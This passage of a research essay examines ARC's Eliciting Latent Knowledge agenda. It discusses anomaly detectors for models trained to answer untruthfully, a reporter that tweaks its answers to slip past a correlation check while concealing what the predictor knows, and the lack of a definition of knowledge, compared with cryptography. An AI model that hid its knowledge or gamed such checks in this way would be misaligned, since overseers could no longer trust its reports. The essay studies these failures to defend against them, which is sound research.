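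Some of the other pairs it proposes do depend on what the model knows. In one, a character in a story gives a wrong answer either because the model doesn't know the right one or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. The same doubt arose about the models trained to make mistakes for Bob. In an early version of that study, Mallen and Belrose (2023) reported that an anomaly detector flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* later tested many detectors on such models and found that they did well on only some tasks. Those detectors compared the model's internal features with those usual in training, which is much cruder than finding an explanation in ARC's sense.

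### Judging explanations by how well they predict

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) settled on a way to measure progress without a full definition. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture about estimating a network's average output. The obvious method is to run the network on N random inputs and average the outputs, which has an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. Under the conjecture, every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets a "mechanistic" program estimate the average at least as accurately as sampling in about the same time.

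An explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second, randomly chosen input and requires the program to do well on average over that input's possible values. The explanation can't depend on this input, so it has to describe something general about the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" either. Roughly, the program must deduce its estimate from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0, then checks a hundred inputs, and the network outputs 1 for each. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1, but ARC's program may correct its estimate only for those hundred inputs. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are firm enough to guide research, which is much the same attitude it took to "knows".

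Good explanations would help most with rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 1 in 10^18, and sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find it. A program given the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in all.

This plan still uses anomaly detection. ARC would train a model to avoid outputs that a second system classifies as catastrophic. A capable model might learn to fool that system, so ARC would also train the model to avoid outputs that the system classifies as safe for an unusual reason.

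### Where ARC's work stands

The formal results so far concern estimation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a mechanistic method can beat sampling for simple networks with wide layers. But these networks have random weights, as they would before training, so they have learned nothing that a reporter could report.

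Trained networks may be much harder to explain. Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described one obstacle in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), speaking only for himself. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would not reveal its mechanisms. ARC hopes to get around the problem by following the network through training and adding to the explanation as each new piece of structure appears.

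Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer couldn't say how it would work, though many colleagues remain optimistic. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, had already recommended a series of critical posts by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, including one about anomaly detection.

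Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, still believes explanations will help developers train models according to what causes an observation and not just how it looks. But he writes in *returning to arc* that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. He thinks good explanations of what neural networks do very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

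## What clear cases cannot establish

ARC turned to explanations without having found a method that survives all of its clear cases. Suppose somebody finds one, and no breaker can describe a definite failure after years of trying. The cases alone would not establish that the method works, which is what the vault's owner would want to conclude.

### Surviving every clear case

The method may still fail under a broad definition of knowledge, as with the reporter that was right about the diamond but wrong about the trapped thief. The breakers may also have missed a clear case.

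Counting the cases that a method has survived doesn't help much. If a lock opens for 1 in 1,000 keys, trying 3,000 randomly chosen keys will reveal the fault about 95% of the time. But a breaker's stories aren't a random sample, and may all be versions of the same theft, so we can't calculate a similar probability that 3,000 of them would reveal a fault in the method.

A method may also lack counterexamples because it is vague. The approaches that Christiano and colleagues found most promising had no clear counterexamples, but they were less concrete than the ones ARC had rejected. One idea was to design penalties so good that even a bad reporter would have to work out the honest translation as a step towards its answers, and then to extract that step. Nobody has written down such penalties, so it is hard for a breaker to find a counterexample. ARC gave less than even odds that anyone could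 improve the penalties this much.

ARC doesn't claim that surviving its game proves a method works. It hopes the game will produce a method that appears to work on paper and is ready to test in practice. It would then try the method on messier predictors and eventually run experiments. It also thinks that handling every clear case would be a very promising step, and perhaps enough for safety if an owner only needs to ask clear questions.

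Researchers would need a larger set of cases than the core C to show that a method works under every acceptable definition. Let U be the set of cases that at least one acceptable definition counts as knowledge. A method with no errors in U works under every acceptable definition, because U contains all the cases that each definition counts.

U may be too large for any practical method to pass. If one acceptable definition counts everything that somebody with unlimited time could infer, U includes the encrypted message without a key. Researchers would first have to agree on which broad definitions to reject, but clear cases were meant to let them postpone that argument.

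### Showing that no method can work

Christiano told Demski that the situation is reversed when someone argues that ELK is impossible, because such arguments very often rely on murky cases. For example, a critic might point out that no reporter can decrypt a message without the key. ARC can reply that the predictor couldn't decrypt it either, so there was no knowledge to elicit.

This reply wouldn't work against an argument built on clear cases. If every possible method fails somewhere in C, then ELK is unsolvable under every acceptable definition. ARC would welcome such a result, since it hopes its game will end with either a solution or a test case that defeats every algorithm it can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. When ARC wrote its report, it didn't think anyone had found a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty.

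It is hard to build a reporter that works in every clear case. Suppose the predictor forecasts the replica's glint by tracking the swap, and the case has all seven features of knowledge. But the predictor's weights are so scrambled that nobody can efficiently find the feature that tracks the swap. The builder can't deny that the predictor knows about the swap, yet it seems no reporter could learn to read that feature.

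The builder can still object to how the predictor came to be scrambled. In a discussion of how to tell mechanisms apart, Christiano argued that finding an unscrambled version of such a program is as easy as finding the scrambled one, so training could find either. The developers can train the predictor and translator together instead of looking for a translator once the predictor is finished, and Christiano hopes that this isn't much harder than training the predictor alone. To rule this out, the breaker would need a proof covering every computationally feasible way of training, which nobody has produced.

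Friedl and colleagues avoid unclear cases by defining belief in advance. Their impossibility theorem applies to training methods that do not distinguish between models tied for the highest reward.

A builder can accept this theorem and still pursue many of ARC's proposals, because they choose between reporters with the same score by penalising slow or complicated ones. The theorem shows that a wide class of methods can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that ELK is unsolvable.

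Extending the proof to a predictor with alien concepts would bring back the unclear cases. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in your own model of the world.

ARC's stance could make it too hard to conclude that ELK is unsolvable. Whenever a critic finds a fact that no method can extract, a defender can say that the predictor didn't really know it. The defender might even cite the failure to extract it as evidence. The research game partly protects against this, because the judges can decide whether a case is clear before anyone knows whether a method can handle it.

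Christiano also told Demski that if somebody found an impossible case, the right response would be to revise the problem statement rather than quietly reinterpret it as "solve ELK wherever it is possible". At the time, Christiano knew of no case that seemed impossible.

These safeguards prevent some bad excuses, but researchers can't use them to decide when to give up. A case that defeats every algorithm ARC can think of might not defeat the next one. The ELK report gave Christiano's estimate of a 25% chance of major progress within a year, so readers can at least check the project's optimism. Within that year, ARC had mostly moved to another approach without finding a solution or proving that none exists.

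### Whether a definition could come first

Christiano and Demski also discussed the order in which to do the work. Christiano wanted to supply the missing definition, but he expected researchers to make a lot of progress before borderline cases mattered, and he suspected that this progress would resolve most of the ambiguity.

Demski replied that a good definition might lead fairly easily to a solution, and was looking for a solution of that kind. Christiano agreed that this was possible and a good reason to try to clarify the definition.

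Demski's own proposal starts from the idea that knowledge has to be usable. If you own a book that explains a very fast way to sort data, then in a practical sense you know how to write the program, unless the book is encrypted.

In the formal version, a predictor has "L-knowledge" of a fact if a short, fast program can read the full record of the predictor's computation and report the fact. The program may output "unknown", but any other answer must be correct in every situation. The program's length K and running time T must satisfy K + log T < L, where L is a chosen limit.

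A definition like this lets researchers state general conjectures and try to prove them, which they can't do by collecting examples. Demski conjectured that if an AI's plans depend on a fact, the AI has L-knowledge of that fact for some fairly low L. If this is true, a reporter that extracted all such knowledge would expose any plan that relied on a hidden theft.

Demski admits that the definition may be too easy to satisfy. A program could recognise the record of one particular night, output a memorised answer for that night, and output "can't tell" for every other night. This program would never be wrong, so if L is high enough to allow it, the predictor counts as knowing how the thief's coin landed, even though nothing in the predictor's computation depends on the coin.

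The definition may also leave out real knowledge. A translation that is right 95% of the time doesn't count at all, and Demski says it isn't obvious that meaningful knowledge always implies L-knowledge. Even when a suitable program exists, finding it may take far too much computation.

Another reason to be careful with this kind of definition is that, by stipulation, a fact is unknown if no program can extract it with little computation. That would defeat some impossibility arguments without making the owner's diamond any safer.

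Clear cases can help correct a definition, as the coin does here. In a separate post, Demski considered the philosopher Robert Nozick's account, on which you know something if it is true, you believe it, you wouldn't believe it if it were false, and you would believe it if it were true. Suppose a predictor sees the first domino in a row tip over and knows that nothing will interfere, so it expects the last one to fall. If somebody reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall. On this reading of "if it were false", the predictor didn't know that the last domino would fall, which seems wrong. Demski therefore preferred to interpret the condition using conditional probabilities.

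Work on definitions can therefore begin before the clear cases run out. A proposed definition that misclassifies the coin or the dominoes can be useful to its author long before it is good enough to use for judging a training method.

### When the obvious verdict is wrong

People learned to recognise knowledge mainly by dealing with other people, whose words usually fit their actions and expectations. Demski describes an exception, a deluded person who thinks water is made of tiny demons but whose predictions all fit ordinary chemistry. It is unclear whether this person knows the chemistry.

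A predictor with a bad reporter has the same kind of split, because its forecasts depend on the theft but it answers that no theft occurred. Friedl and colleagues note that some philosophers locate beliefs in internal representations and others define them by behaviour. The first group should find the fake diamond case clear, but the second might say that the system has no settled belief, since answering questions is behaviour too.

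ARC can reply that the owner wants the information behind the forecast, whether or not a philosopher would call it knowledge. That is a good reason to use the case, but it means the case is clear partly because of what the owner wants.

ARC has already had reason to doubt the seemingly obvious verdict that a predictor must "know" about a hack to forecast the hacked camera's footage. A predictor that worked like the Fermat test might forecast the footage without "knowing" about the hack. The full list of seven features excludes such a predictor, but a judge relying on a first impression could easily have accepted it as a clear case.

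People may also disagree about which cases are clear. Demski imagined a reporter that gives the answers humans would reach if they could study the predictor's computation indefinitely, and thought any counterexample would have to be "philosophically borderline", because no argument could show that the predictor's supposed knowledge tracked the truth. But in the discussion of debate, ARC's side was willing to credit a predictor with a belief that nobody could justify to a person. The two views may be compatible if a long record of accurate forecasts counts as an argument, but a judge would have to decide whether it does before using the case.

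Vivid examples can also steer researchers towards methods that fit those examples. ARC first thought the core problem was finding any loss function that assigns a lower loss to the direct translator than to the human simulator. It later found several techniques that seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem.

One of these looks for odd correlations. Suppose a robber usually succeeds, but the vault stops the robber 1% of the time and tampers with the camera 1% of the time. The diamond then looks safe about 2% of the time. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which looks harmless but raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor's forecasts account for this effect, which people don't understand.

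With these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The human simulator thinks that a successful defence and a hacked camera are equally good explanations of the footage, and that one of them is enough. The direct translator reports what the predictor expects:

| Reported by | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Hardly ever | About 6% |
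| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |

Tampering and a successful defence should be unrelated, so developers could penalise a reporter whose answers make them look like alternatives. This penalty would count against the human simulator.

The check works against the human simulator, but ARC described another reporter that gets around it. This reporter starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for correlations that the check would catch, and changes its answers just enough to remove them. It passes the check but still doesn't report what the predictor knows.

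ARC guards against this mainly by letting the breaker invent new bad reporters. ARC also says it considered several simple test cases besides the Bayes net, and that similar counterexamples apply to all of them. This makes its conclusions less likely to depend on one picture of how a predictor works.

The influence of the vault story is harder to remove because all the contest's entrants started from it. Most explored approaches that ARC already knew. Perhaps there are only a few good ideas, but people who start from the same example may also tend to think of the same ones.

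### What definitions did for cryptography

Cryptographers once had to judge their work in much the same way. Rogaway (2004) writes in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that before 1982, people could gain confidence in a scheme only if smart people had tried and failed to find an attack. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali then gave a precise definition of privacy for encrypted messages. They also described an encryption method and proved that it met the definition, assuming that a certain computational problem is hard.

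A definition of this kind specifies what an attacker may do and what counts as a successful attack. One of Rogaway's examples is a generator that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. A testing program D receives either the generator's output (game 1) or truly random strings (game 0), and says which game it thinks it is playing. Its advantage is:

Adv(D) = Pr[D says "1" in game 1] − Pr[D says "1" in game 0]

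If a bad generator turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros, a program that outputs 1 only when it sees 200 zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost perfect. With a good generator, every program that runs in a reasonable time has only a tiny advantage. This includes programs that nobody has thought of yet, whereas ARC's breaker can use only counterexamples that somebody has thought of.

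Rogaway recommends separating what sort of thing an object is from how good it is. ARC has done the easier half by specifying M+'s inputs, outputs, speed and loss. But how good M+'s answers are depends on what it "knows". In cryptography, whoever runs the game can see whether D guessed correctly, but someone scoring a reporter has to decide what the predictor's internal activity means.

This difference makes a definition harder to write for ELK, but the definition might not have to capture the ordinary meaning of "know". For example, the usual definition of security for a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size blocks, lets the attacker choose any blocks and see them encrypted. Real attackers often can't do this, but Rogaway defends the definition mostly on the grounds that it works. Good ciphers seem to meet it, and cryptographers can use it to prove that larger systems are secure.

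A definition of knowledge for ELK could likewise be too broad, provided that some practical method could meet it. Demski argued that this would be safe, since a reporter does no harm by sometimes giving the truth when the predictor didn't quite know it. Rogaway (2012) argues in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* that people invent definitions rather than discover them. If that is also true of ELK, researchers needn't wait for a solution to reveal what knowledge is.

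Researchers might not need a cut-off either. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare popularised an approach of reporting the attacker's advantage as a number without ever defining "secure". Users decide how much advantage they can tolerate. In the example of the glinting replica, researchers could report how much worse the forecast would have scored if the reporter's answer were right, without setting a cut-off for knowledge. They would still have to specify the imagined world used for the comparison.

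Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at security definitions*, are more sceptical. They found surprising uncertainty about which definitions are right, even for basic tools such as digital signatures. They also argue that logically elegant definitions overlook many types of attack. A proof gives no protection against an attack that its definition leaves out. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, a later overview of their work, gives side channels as one example of where definitions are inadequate. Side-channel attacks use information the computer leaks as it works, such as how long a calculation takes.

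According to the blog post *Psst—It's The Definition*, Goldwasser and Micali won the Turing Award mainly for creating the "right" definition of security, but even that definition needed some work after their original paper.

A definition of honesty can be incomplete in the same way. Friedl and colleagues count the most probable answer as the honest one. Suppose a predictor gives a 40% chance that the diamond is in the vault, 35% that it is in the robber's pack and 25% that it is abroad. By this definition, the reporter is honest if it answers "in the vault" when asked where the diamond is, and "no" when asked whether it is in the vault, since "no" has a probability of 60%. An owner who asked only the first question would get the wrong impression from an answer that meets the definition.

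Friedl and colleagues say that one could interpret the question differently, for example as a request for probabilities, and would then need a different definition of honesty. They interpreted it as a request for a best guess, partly because language models usually make plain assertions. Writing the definition down lets others see this choice and object to it.

Cryptographers still try to break schemes that have security proofs, and researchers should do the same for ELK methods that have proofs. A proof could cover every case its definition describes, and breakers would look for cases the definition missed.

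The history partly supports ARC's decision to start without a definition. Rogaway admits to greatly simplifying the story, and lists several earlier papers that set the context for Goldwasser and Micali. But Rogaway thinks definitions are worthwhile even without proofs, because they help people think and keep them from talking past each other. Postponing a definition therefore means going without these benefits, even while every known method still fails in obvious ways.

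### Signs that a project needs a definition

Several things can show a research team that its clear cases are no longer enough:

- The judges agree on every detail of how the predictor works, but still disagree about whether it knew. Adding more detail won't help if they are using the word differently.
- A counterexample seems convincing until someone tries to write it out, and the attempt keeps failing at the step where the predictor "knows" something. One failure like this may be a flaw in the story. If it keeps happening with different stories, the team is probably relying on an idea of knowledge that it hasn't examined.
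- Skilled breakers have tried hard to defeat a precisely described method and can find only debatable failures. The team now needs to know whether the method works, and more clear cases won't tell it.
- Somebody wants to prove a general result. To prove that a method works, it is best to use the broadest definition that the method can meet. To prove that no method can work, it is best to use the narrowest acceptable one.
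- Two teams study the same model and disagree about whether it lied, because one goes by what it says in other contexts and the other by its internal activity. They need to agree on what would count as a belief before they can compare their lie detectors.
- A program has to make the judgments. A training loss or an automatic benchmark may have to score millions of answers, and it can't set the unclear ones aside unless somebody has told it how to recognise them.
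- A developer wants to promise customers that a system reports what it knows. The customers will ask questions that no breaker ever considered, and they need to know which of the answers the promise covers.
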